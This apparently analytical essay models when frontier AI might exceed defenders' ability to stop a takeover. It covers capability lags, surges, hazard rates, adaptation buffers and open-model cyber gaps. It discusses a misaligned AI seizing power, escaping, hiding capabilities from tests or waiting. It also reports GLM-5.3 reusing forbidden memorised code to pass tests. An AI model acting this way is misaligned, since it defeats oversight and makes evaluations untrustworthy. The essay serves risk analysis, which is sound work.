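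People agree less about g than the 10% suggests, because they extend different trends. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months. At that pace, the fixed-threshold crossing moves from year 4 to year 7, and the crossing with s = 0.5 moves from year 7 to year 13. A forum post on METR's 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizeable part of spending on computing power and can no longer grow so quickly.

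The writer Ramez Naam thinks the benchmark trend is the wrong one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares METR-style estimates with data on how AI performs at real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, AI completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Adding five to the margin moves the fixed-threshold crossing from year 4 to about year 5.7, and the crossing with s = 0.5 from year 7 to about year 10.3. Naam also finds that the real-work horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend, which would push both dates back further. A takeover attempt is probably more like messy real work than a benchmark. But some parts of it, such as breaking into a computer, have a clear test of success, and AI is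 best at tasks like that.

Adoption can also lower the threshold, for instance by giving AI systems the wide permissions in high-stakes settings that *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns about. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental progress could weaken human control, because people lose influence over the economy and the state as AI replaces their labour, and voting and consumer choice become weaker checks. If such changes lower the threshold by one doubling a year, and nothing raises it, then B(t) = 12 − t and the crossing comes in year 3.

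That is only one year earlier than the fixed-threshold date, because the frontier moves so fast that the threshold has little time to fall. Dependence on AI matters more if progress is slow. If the frontier doubles once a year, it reaches a fixed threshold in year 12, but it reaches a threshold that falls by one doubling a year in year 6.

### A surge and a jump

In all these cases the frontier grows at a steady pace, so a window that opens stays open. This changes if progress speeds up for a while. Suppose s and L are both 1, and from year 3 the frontier grows at 15 doublings a year for 18 months, then returns to its old pace.

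| Year | Frontier | Threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 3.2 | 12 | 18.6 | 6.6 |
| 3.75 | 20.25 | 20.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 21 | −3 |
| 4.5 | 31.5 | 28.5 | −3 |
| 4.75 | 32.25 | 32.25 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 34.5 | 43.5 | 9 |

For the first year of the surge, defenders are still applying what the frontier gained before the surge began, and the margin falls by 12 doublings a year, reaching zero in year 3.75. From year 4 the threshold rises as fast as the frontier, and after the surge ends in year 4.5 the threshold catches up. The window closes in year 4.75, after one year. A forecaster who kept the threshold at 12 would report a crossing in year 3.2 and expect the danger to be permanent.

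When s is 1, a window is open exactly when the frontier has gained more than m doublings during the past L years, which here means more than 12 in the past year. A surge of this strength opens a window only if it lasts more than nine months. If it lasts three years instead of 18 months, the window stays open for two and a half years, and if it never ends, the window never closes. A doubling of the pace, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), gives six doublings in a year and opens no window under these assumptions.

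If a single jump replaces the surge, the frontier grows at three doublings a year and gains 10 more overnight in year 3. The margin falls from 9 to −1 and stays there for a year, because the frontier and the threshold both keep rising at their usual pace. Exactly one year after the jump, defenders put it to use, the threshold rises by 10, and the margin returns to 9.

The window is therefore exactly as long as the lag, and the size of the jump determines only whether a window opens. A jump of 20 doublings would also open a one-year window, and a jump of 8 would open none. This depends on s being 1. If only half of the jump ever reaches defenders, the same jump in year 3 opens a window that never closes, because the threshold then recovers by only five doublings, which is not enough.

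Shortening the lag helps in either case. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer deciding when to release an AI that both defenders and attackers can use. Building and testing a repair takes longer than launching an attack, so attackers gain more if both sides get the AI on the same day. Giving defenders early access makes up for this, and was the developer's best choice in 80–95% of the simulated cases. These percentages rest on estimates from language models acting as a panel of experts, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

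Early access for defenders helps less against a misaligned AI than against a human attacker. A human attacker has to wait for the release, but a misaligned AI inside the company has the full capability from the first day. The lag, L, also starts that day, because the frontier includes AI that only the developer can use. If a company keeps a new model to itself for six months and defenders then need six more to put it to use, L is one year. Giving defenders access immediately would shorten both L and the window after a jump to six months.

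### Leads in years and leads in ideas

The surge opens a window because the lag stays at one year while a year of progress grows from 3 doublings to 15. Kokotajlo makes the same distinction between time and progress in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination). There he revisits his argument that a project 0.3 to 3 years ahead of its rivals could take over the world, and explains that he had confused two measures of a lead. A lead in ideas is the number of discoveries that the leader has and its rivals lack. A lead in clock time is how long the rivals would need to reach the leader's current position.

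His toy model has several projects that discover ideas, and a project discovers new ideas faster when it has more ideas to use. A project can publish an idea, which makes it available to everyone, or hoard it. If every project hoards everything, the leader's advantage in ideas keeps growing, but its lead in clock time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds after the other. If each car's speed increases by 3 metres per second every second, they are 13.5 metres apart when the second car sets off and 76.5 metres apart seven seconds later, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

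He wrongly expected the lead in clock time to last when most progress is shared. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public sources, he compares this to a strong wind pushing two cars equally. Cars 60 metres apart are three seconds apart at 20 metres per second but only one second apart at 60. Similarly, a project that is 90 ideas ahead of a field producing 30 a year has a three-year lead, but if the field produces 300 a year, the lead is less than four months. He now thinks this makes it harder for one project to get far enough ahead, to the extent that many projects contribute to progress. He still thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when takeoff begins would probably do so.

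The effect of a surge on defenders depends on whether their lag behind the frontier is fixed in years or in doublings. A lag of one year at the ordinary pace is three doublings. If defenders always trail by three doublings, however fast the frontier moves, their lag shrinks to about ten weeks during the surge, the margin stays at 9 and no window opens. Even cutting the lag from 12 months to nine and a half would be enough to prevent a window, because the frontier would then gain fewer than 12 doublings before defenders catch up with it.

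The kind of lag depends on what takes up the time. As AI improves, it can write a repair faster, but a hospital still has to test the repair, find a night when it can restart its systems, and get somebody to approve the work. A commenter on the review similarly argued that leaks and spying depend on social arrangements that may not speed up as much as technology does, so a leader might find it easier to hoard ideas than in the past. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive lead more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

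Research on computer security gives some support to the idea that speeding up attackers and defenders equally can leave defenders worse off. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model software flaws as a queue waiting for repair, with a growing population of attackers for each flaw. The expected number of break-ins per flaw stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they repair them. When AI speeds up both sides equally, a different step can become the slowest part of the defence, and the expected number of break-ins can become infinite. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) includes an example of the s = 0 case, in which only attackers use AI, and the rate of break-ins rises by more than the factor by which AI speeds up the attack. Both are mathematical models of software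 repair, so they show that such outcomes are possible but not how likely they are.

### From windows to total risk

To turn windows into a probability of catastrophe, the model needs a hazard rate. Let it be 0.2 a year while a window is open and zero otherwise. If windows are open for T years in total, the probability of a catastrophe is

1 − e^(−0.2 × T).

At a constant hazard rate of 0.2 per year, the probability of a catastrophe is about 18% over a one-year window and about 86% over ten years. Multiplying 0.2 by the number of years works for short windows but would give 200% for ten years, because it would count catastrophes in worlds that had already had one. Only the total time matters, so two six-month windows carry the same total risk as a single one-year window.

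In the surge, a forecaster with a fixed threshold dates the danger to year 3.2, and one with a moving threshold dates it to year 3.75, less than seven months later. But by year 13.2 the first expects an 86% chance of catastrophe and the second expects 18%. Readers can't infer this difference from a published crossing date, because it comes entirely from the window closing when the threshold moves and staying open when it doesn't.

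Delaying the danger window reduces total risk much less in the long run if nothing ends the danger. With s = 0.5 and steady growth, the window opens in year 7, compared with year 4 for a fixed threshold. By year 14 the total risk is 75% instead of 86%, and both figures keep rising towards 100%. But if the danger ends in year 9, for example because developers have learned to build reliably aligned AI, the fixed threshold leaves five years of exposure and a 63% risk, while the rising threshold leaves two years and 33%.

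*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that takeoff speed does not affect the outcome. With s = 0, the model gives the same result. Faster growth brings the crossing forward, but at any pace the window stays open and the risk eventually approaches certainty. With s = 1, speed can determine whether a window opens, because steady growth of three doublings a year opens none and a surge of 15 a year does. So the disagreement is largely about whether anything defenders gain from weaker AI would still protect them against a superintelligence. If it would not, B(t) has a ceiling, and the frontier will eventually pass it.

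Those figures also assume that the AI at the frontier is misaligned. Suppose instead that the chance of misalignment is one in five, and that the hazard rate is 0.2 per year if the AI is misaligned and zero otherwise. The risk is then about 3.6% over one year and 17% over ten, and it can never exceed 20%. The moving threshold still matters, but the absolute difference in risk between a short window and a permanent one is smaller.

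### What the model leaves out

The model puts capability on a single scale, although METR's measurements don't support this. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its figures come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and that it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. If the horizons for two kinds of work differ by a factor of 1,000, the gap is about ten doublings, which is nearly the whole of m.

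*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to widen the tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models did worse where the work called for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar spread within the company's research, where agents had a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

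Offence and defence may also need different abilities. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that one model could help attackers by being slightly better at finding flaws, while another helps defenders by being better at writing repairs. Forecasters can handle this by running the forecasting model separately for each route to takeover and taking the earliest crossing, since an AI needs only one route that works. Suppose the computer route has s = 1 and never opens, and the persuasion route has a margin of 15 doublings, growth of 1.5 doublings a year and no defensive progress. The earliest crossing then comes in year 10, on the persuasion route, which attracts less study.

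Even for a single route, nobody knows s or L. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of releasing AI openly, lists six unmeasured quantities that such models need. One is the time from getting access to an AI to having tested protection in place, which is a large part of L. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) simulates flaws spreading through connected systems and treats its results as qualitative because the simulation is synthetic. How much AI speeds up the work is also uncertain, and may vary between codebases. The paper suggests calibrating such models with companies' repair records, and says even partial data from one large organisation should help materially.

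The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. Outside researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, found fewer in the software of the firms with access and turned to other companies' software, so some of the benefit probably spread to those companies.

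This is decent evidence that s was above zero for those firms, but it doesn't give a value, because a count of repaired flaws doesn't show how much more capable an attacker now has to be. The evidence also comes from some of the best-equipped defenders in the world. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) predicts that defenders with little money or expertise will gain little from AI in the short term. In the model, a large software firm with s = 0.9 and a lag of six months would be safe until about year 35, while a small hospital with s = 0.25 and a lag of three years would be safe until about year 4. Breaking into a hospital falls far short of taking over the world, so the forecaster still has to decide which defenders a takeover would have to get past.

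The share s may also change over time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will eventually favour defenders in software because it will help write new code with fewer flaws. The paper also argues that this advantage will be small at first, because most code in use was old and the AI of 2025 was much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. If this is right, a forecaster who measured s today and kept it constant would put the crossing too early, or miss that a window could close.

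A constant hazard rate is the crudest assumption, because an AI just above the threshold has a serious chance of taking over and one far above it presumably has a better chance. Suppose instead that the hazard rate is 0.1 a year for every doubling by which the frontier exceeds the threshold. The one-year window in the surge then carries a risk of about 20%, close to the earlier figure. With a fixed threshold, the excess keeps growing, and the risk reaches about 72% by the end of the surge in year 4.5, 16 months after the crossing. The constant rate therefore understates the difference between the two forecasts in the early years.

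The hazard rate could instead fall with time. Say there is a one in five chance that the AI is misaligned, and the average hazard rate starts at 4% a year. If the window stays open for five years without a catastrophe, the chance that the AI is misaligned drops to about 8%, and the average hazard rate drops to under 2% a year. Those five years are weaker evidence of alignment if developers keep replacing the AI with new systems, each of which might be misaligned for its own reasons. They are also weaker evidence if a misaligned AI might choose to wait, because the hazard rate then depends on the AI's plans as well as its capability.

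## Risk that peaks before defences spread

A danger window closes if defenders catch up, so risk can fall while AI keeps improving. An attacker needs only one method that works on one badly protected target, while defenders have to install protection nearly everywhere. Suppose a new AI finds a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations use. An attacker with that AI can break into one of them the same day, but defenders have to write a repair and install it 10,000 times. If half of the remaining organisations install it each month, 5,000 are still exposed after one month and 78 after seven, so the risk from the flaw peaks early and then falls.

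According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victims haven't repaired yet, partly because testing and installing a repair takes time. Once a repair is published, attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. Turning this comparison into a working attack used to take scarce experts. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on this task with 21 repairs to the core of Windows, whose source code is not available. The model crashed the machine in 18 cases, and it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control. Its first demonstration of a flaw took 31 minutes, and the slowest of the eight attacks took under six hours. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a similar result from October 2026 for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese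 company Z.ai that anyone can download. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using repairs that the developers had published but not yet shipped.

People disagree about how quickly protection can spread. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different kinds of protection. An email provider can add a filter that protects all its customers overnight, but each hospital has to repair its own scanners.

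### Spending that helps attackers first

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both sides spend more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises their result for computer security as showing that extra spending by both sides tends to help the attacker when both spend little and the defender when both spend a lot.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

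1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 39% |
| 99% | 9% |

An AI that makes attackers and defenders equally better at finding flaws raises the risk at first and lowers it later. The attacker rarely finds anything when both sides search badly, and once both search well, the defender has usually found the same flaw.

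The fall in risk depends on defenders installing their repairs. If an organisation installs only 90% of them, its risk at the bottom of the table is 68% instead of 9%, and it would still be 65% if both sides found every flaw. The fall also depends on the defender improving as fast as the attacker. If the defender still finds only 5% of flaws when the attacker finds 95%, the attacker is almost certain to have a way in. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that the fall in risk assumes companies invest in defence, which is a safe assumption for leading technology firms but not for everyone else. If programmers keep adding code with new flaws, there will always be some that the defender hasn't had time to find.

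*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models the opposite order, in which each unit of spending on AI initially helps the defender more than the attacker. But the more the defender relies on AI, the more the attacker gains by undermining it, so the defender's own spending can erode its advantage. Such erosion is plausible for a bank that replaces its fraud investigators with an AI, since a criminal who learns to fool the AI can fool the whole bank. It is less plausible for software repair, because a repaired flaw stays closed.

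"Balance" can also mean several things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of an attack, among others, and questions whether it is useful to ask which side is ahead overall. The number of successful attacks could fall while the damage from the worst one grows. A takeover forecast depends on the worst attack, so fewer successful attacks are weak evidence that the danger has passed.

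### Adaptation buffers

Defenders can also prepare before attackers get a new capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time they have to do so an adaptation buffer. It lasts from when frontier models gain a capability until models that everyone can get have it too, and during that time people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI.

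Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed level of capability. Few organisations can afford to train the best model of the day, so a government can keep track of them. But once somebody has built an AI that can help a novice attack a power grid, copying that ability gets cheaper every year. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium. She would rather delay the spread and use the delay well.

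Much of the preparation need not involve AI. Her examples, offered as a sketch, include training the people who run critical infrastructure, planning for recovery from a major cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues similarly for combining adaptation with limits on AI itself, since society typically adapts to the risks of a new technology over time.

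The length of exposure is the preparation time minus the buffer. If the buffer is six months and preparation takes 15, people are exposed for nine months. Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of dangerous capabilities, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting them earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. In this example, either nine months of extra warning or a nine-month delay would remove the exposure.

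Toner accepts that this might fail. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Infrastructure operators might find it extremely hard to change how they work. And if AI advances very quickly, several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, in which case she is pessimistic about humanity's chances.

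People also have to use the buffer while it lasts. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

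### Why leading developers get there first

Toner's buffer exists because the developers who spend most on computing usually reach a capability before anyone else. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this tends to continue even as training gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect), but it also lets developers train a better model on any budget, including the largest (the performance effect).

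Suppose a large company, a medium-sized firm and an individual all want an AI that can find serious software flaws. As costs fall, the large company can afford one first, then the medium-sized firm, and eventually the individual. But by then the company can afford a much better AI and use it to find and repair flaws before the weaker models find them. Toner's argument depends only on advance warning, whereas this one also depends on the leaders having the better AI when the attacks come.

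The basic model assumes that everyone's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop these assumptions. Leading developers have increased their budgets faster than others and keep many discoveries secret, which widens the gap. But if a developer publishes its model's weights, or a thief steals them, the capability spreads without anyone having to pay for the training again. If this happens as soon as training ends, there is no buffer.

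There are other exceptions. In some fields, improving a model eventually stops making it more useful, so smaller developers catch up, although a large company can still run more copies. People may also discover a model's dangerous abilities only after its release, so the buffer passes without anyone knowing what to prepare for. The first dangerous model might not come from a big developer. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3 in the same year, and similar tools could help someone design a weapon.

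Some attacks are also hard to stop even with better AI. Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the effect of more investment varied widely between military examples, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one study suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The risk from a pathogen could therefore rise as the capability spreads and stay high, unlike the risk from a software flaw.

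### Growth and total risk

A buffer concerns one capability at a time. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether the total risk of existential catastrophe could rise and then fall as a whole society grows richer. They call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Economists use a similar name for the idea that pollution rises when a poor country industrialises and falls once it is rich enough to pay for cleaner air.

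In the model, new technology raises consumption but can also create risk. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose becomes more valuable, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Faster growth brings this safer period closer and shortens the time society spends at each level of technology. For example, if a level carries a risk of 1% a year, the total risk is about 18% over 20 years and about 10% over ten. Faster growth can therefore raise the risk per year for a while and still reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that stopping growth isn't safe if a dangerous technology already exists. They find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

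An early draft, written by Aschenbrenner alone, described the present as a possible "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend much on preventing this. It also warned that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy adds a lot of risk and the returns to safety research fall quickly.

The fall in risk also depends on society choosing its safety spending well. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the research, one commenter objected that even a rich country may build dangerous weapons out of fear of conquest. AI companies are in a similar position if each fears losing to a rival. Timing is also a problem, because at 3% annual growth incomes take more than 23 years to double. A forecaster who expects AI to reach the takeover threshold within ten years therefore can't count on wealth to pay for safety in time, unless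 AI itself makes growth much faster.

### Risk per year and risk per step

Growing faster through a dangerous period reduces only the risk that builds up over time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls this state risk and contrasts it with step risk, which comes from making a particular transition. A patient with an untreated heart condition faces a state risk every month. The operation that would cure it carries a step risk, which would not halve if the surgeon worked twice as fast. Having the operation sooner reduces the total state risk, so waiting makes sense only if the operation becomes safer in the meantime.

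Unrepaired software creates state risk, since every extra month gives attackers more chances. Switching on a much more capable AI when nobody can check whether it is aligned creates step risk. Suppose developers build three more generations of frontier AI, and each has a 5% chance of seizing power soon after it starts running. The total risk is about 14% whether the three generations take one year or five. Slowing down helps if developers use the time to lower that 5% chance.

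Faster AI progress might not even reduce the state risk. Suppose it halves the buffer from six months to three, while hospitals still take 15 months to prepare, so they are exposed for 12 months instead of nine. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on protection speeding up along with the technology, which is less likely if the delays come from testing, training and approval.

### How long the buffer is

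Researchers usually estimate the buffer by measuring how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, it found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient because the open model has to come out ahead in only 5% of the calculations that allow for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

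Even that may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, and closed developers don't always release their best models. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It adds that private tests may make open models look worse than they are if the companies hosting the models run them badly.

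Hacking matters more for the buffer than general ability does. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the open model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws or breaking codes, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to a closed model from four months earlier, and its overall ability to one from six months earlier.

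GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) placed it 6–7 months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. That lag is longer than AISI's estimate of four months on short tasks, but the two organisations used different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the gap is growing. All these estimates put the gap in hacking ability since the start of 2025 at between four and ten months. At the earlier model's pace of three doublings a year, six months is one and a half doublings.

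These tests show what a model can do in an exercise, usually with nobody trying to stop it. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes another problem, found by the security company Irregular. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code it remembered from training, which could inflate scores meant to measure its ability to find new flaws. If open models depend on this more than closed ones, they are further behind than the benchmarks suggest, but Irregular had seen closed models do it too.

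The gap between two releases is also a poor guide to when defenders will be ready. A closed model may come out in January and an equally good open one in July, while a hospital that started preparing in March won't finish until the following year. Some attackers will take months to adopt the open model, and others will have bypassed the closed model's safeguards before July. Lower costs may speed attackers up, since AISI's network exercise cost about $85 with a closed model and as little as $1.19 with an open one.

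### Giving defenders access first

A developer can try to make better use of the buffer by giving defenders a new model before anyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which let selected defenders use Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI later released the hacking capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra in stages, but Glasswing has had longer to produce results.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Their head start ended within about five months, when GLM-5.3 offered, in Anthropic's judgment, similarly strong abilities with weak safeguards. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a test of attacks on the Chrome browser,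 and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in stressing the danger of open ones, but the two scores are close.

Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found ten thousand flaws, or about 200 each. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*, an essay on the project's early results, argues that finding flaws was never going to be the hard part. A more informative figure would be the share of those flaws that users had repaired on their own machines by the time GLM-5.3 became available. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access found that those with access disclosed more flaws and repaired them no more slowly. That is encouraging, but the comparison didn't measure how many customers installed the repairs. If customers hadn't installed them, Glasswing may have helped attackers in the short term, since every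 published repair points to a flaw.

Early access also leaves out defenders who aren't on the list or whose requests look like attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It also delayed releasing the weights to finish its safety work, Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people use the weights once they are public.

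Defenders may also do better by responding to break-ins faster than by searching for every flaw. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender chooses its protection and an attacker then decides whether an attack is worth the cost. When attacks were very cheap, the defender did best to put all its extra money into responding faster rather than finding flaws. This didn't always make attacks unprofitable, but it made long break-ins less likely. The result fits a world where an attack costs $1,000 or less. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a later phase in which organisations use AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software they run, without waiting for its maker. Somebody would still have to test the repairs.

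### When the attacker is the frontier AI

Toner states that her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. She writes that people have a lot of experience adapting to powerful new tools in the wrong hands, but none dealing with machines smarter than themselves. The exposure also lasts longer, because a misaligned AI at the frontier, unlike a criminal, doesn't have to wait for an open model. In the earlier example, it lasts the full 15 months instead of nine, even if defenders get access on the first day.

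The buffer still helps against a misaligned AI that trails the frontier, such as a copy of an open model that somebody has set loose. GLM-5.3 is not close to being able to take over the world, but it shows how the two problems could combine. Irregular found that it completed three of 13 realistic attack scenarios and repeatedly reproduced memorised code after testers had explicitly forbidden this. If a much stronger model behaved like this and escaped, defenders would have closed models several months ahead of it, but they would also need to trust those models.

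Pilz and colleagues propose that leading developers use their best models to defend everyone. This proposal has a similar condition, because a misaligned defender would have access to the systems it protects. The developer could use an older model that it trusts more, but the defenders would be weaker than the attacker. Older models can still be useful, because a defender can run many copies and checking work is often easier than doing it.

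A ransomware gang can choose the worst-protected hospital in the country, but an AI seeking lasting control of the world also has to deal with armies, intelligence agencies and large technology firms, some of which will be the first to get new protection. The early peak in risk comes mainly from slow defenders, so it should be higher for ransomware than for takeover. Slow defenders still add to takeover risk, because an AI could use their computers and money to prepare to confront better-protected organisations. But a forecaster can't infer the date of greatest takeover risk from how long hospitals take to patch their software.

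The risk may also not fall between peaks. Suppose developers produce a new generation of AI every six months, each with a new dangerous ability, and society takes 15 months to prepare for each one. Two more generations then arrive before society is ready for the first. For the risk to fall, preparation has to take less time than the gap between generations, or some of it has to work against abilities that nobody has seen yet. Being able to run a power station without AI, for example, works against both known and unseen abilities.

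Earlier warning could replace some of the missing buffer. If researchers could reliably recognise a dangerous capability one doubling before it arrived, society would have four months to prepare at the current pace, and 24 days during a surge of 15 doublings a year. The warning would also have to come from tests that a misaligned AI can't fool by hiding what it can do.

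## Windows opened by jumps in capability

A capability jump is a gain at the frontier much larger than the recent trend would produce in the same time. A warning that comes one doubling ahead is little help if several doublings arrive together. In the earlier model, a large enough jump opens a danger window that lasts until defenders catch up. A jump could come from AI that speeds up AI research, from an AI gaining one missing skill that makes its other skills useful, or from a model that its developer uses privately for months. A jump raises the risk of takeover only if the AI gets ahead of the defenders, so a leap in a benchmark score is less worrying if defenders can use the same model the next day.

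### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI does more of the work of AI research, the next AI may arrive sooner and do even more of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how quickly research effort would grow once AIs contribute as much as human researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. If AIs and humans each contribute one unit of effort this year, next year humans would contribute about 1.04 and AIs 25, making the total 13 times larger. This may be an underestimate, because developers could use their gains to build smarter AIs instead of running more of them.

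Thirteen times the effort won't make progress 13 times faster if researchers are waiting for computers to run their experiments. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his model of the future. Nobody has seen what happens when there is far more research talent than computing power, and he thinks the feedback could fizzle out or "go vertical".

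The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares the feedback to nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron, the reaction dies out. If it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction runs away, although the individual neutrons behave just as before. AI research could have a similar tipping point. Suppose the frontier's next doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, because new ideas get harder to find faster than AI speeds up the search, progress slows down. If r is 0.8, the doublings take 4 months, then 3.2, then 2.6, and so on, and all of them together take

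4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months.

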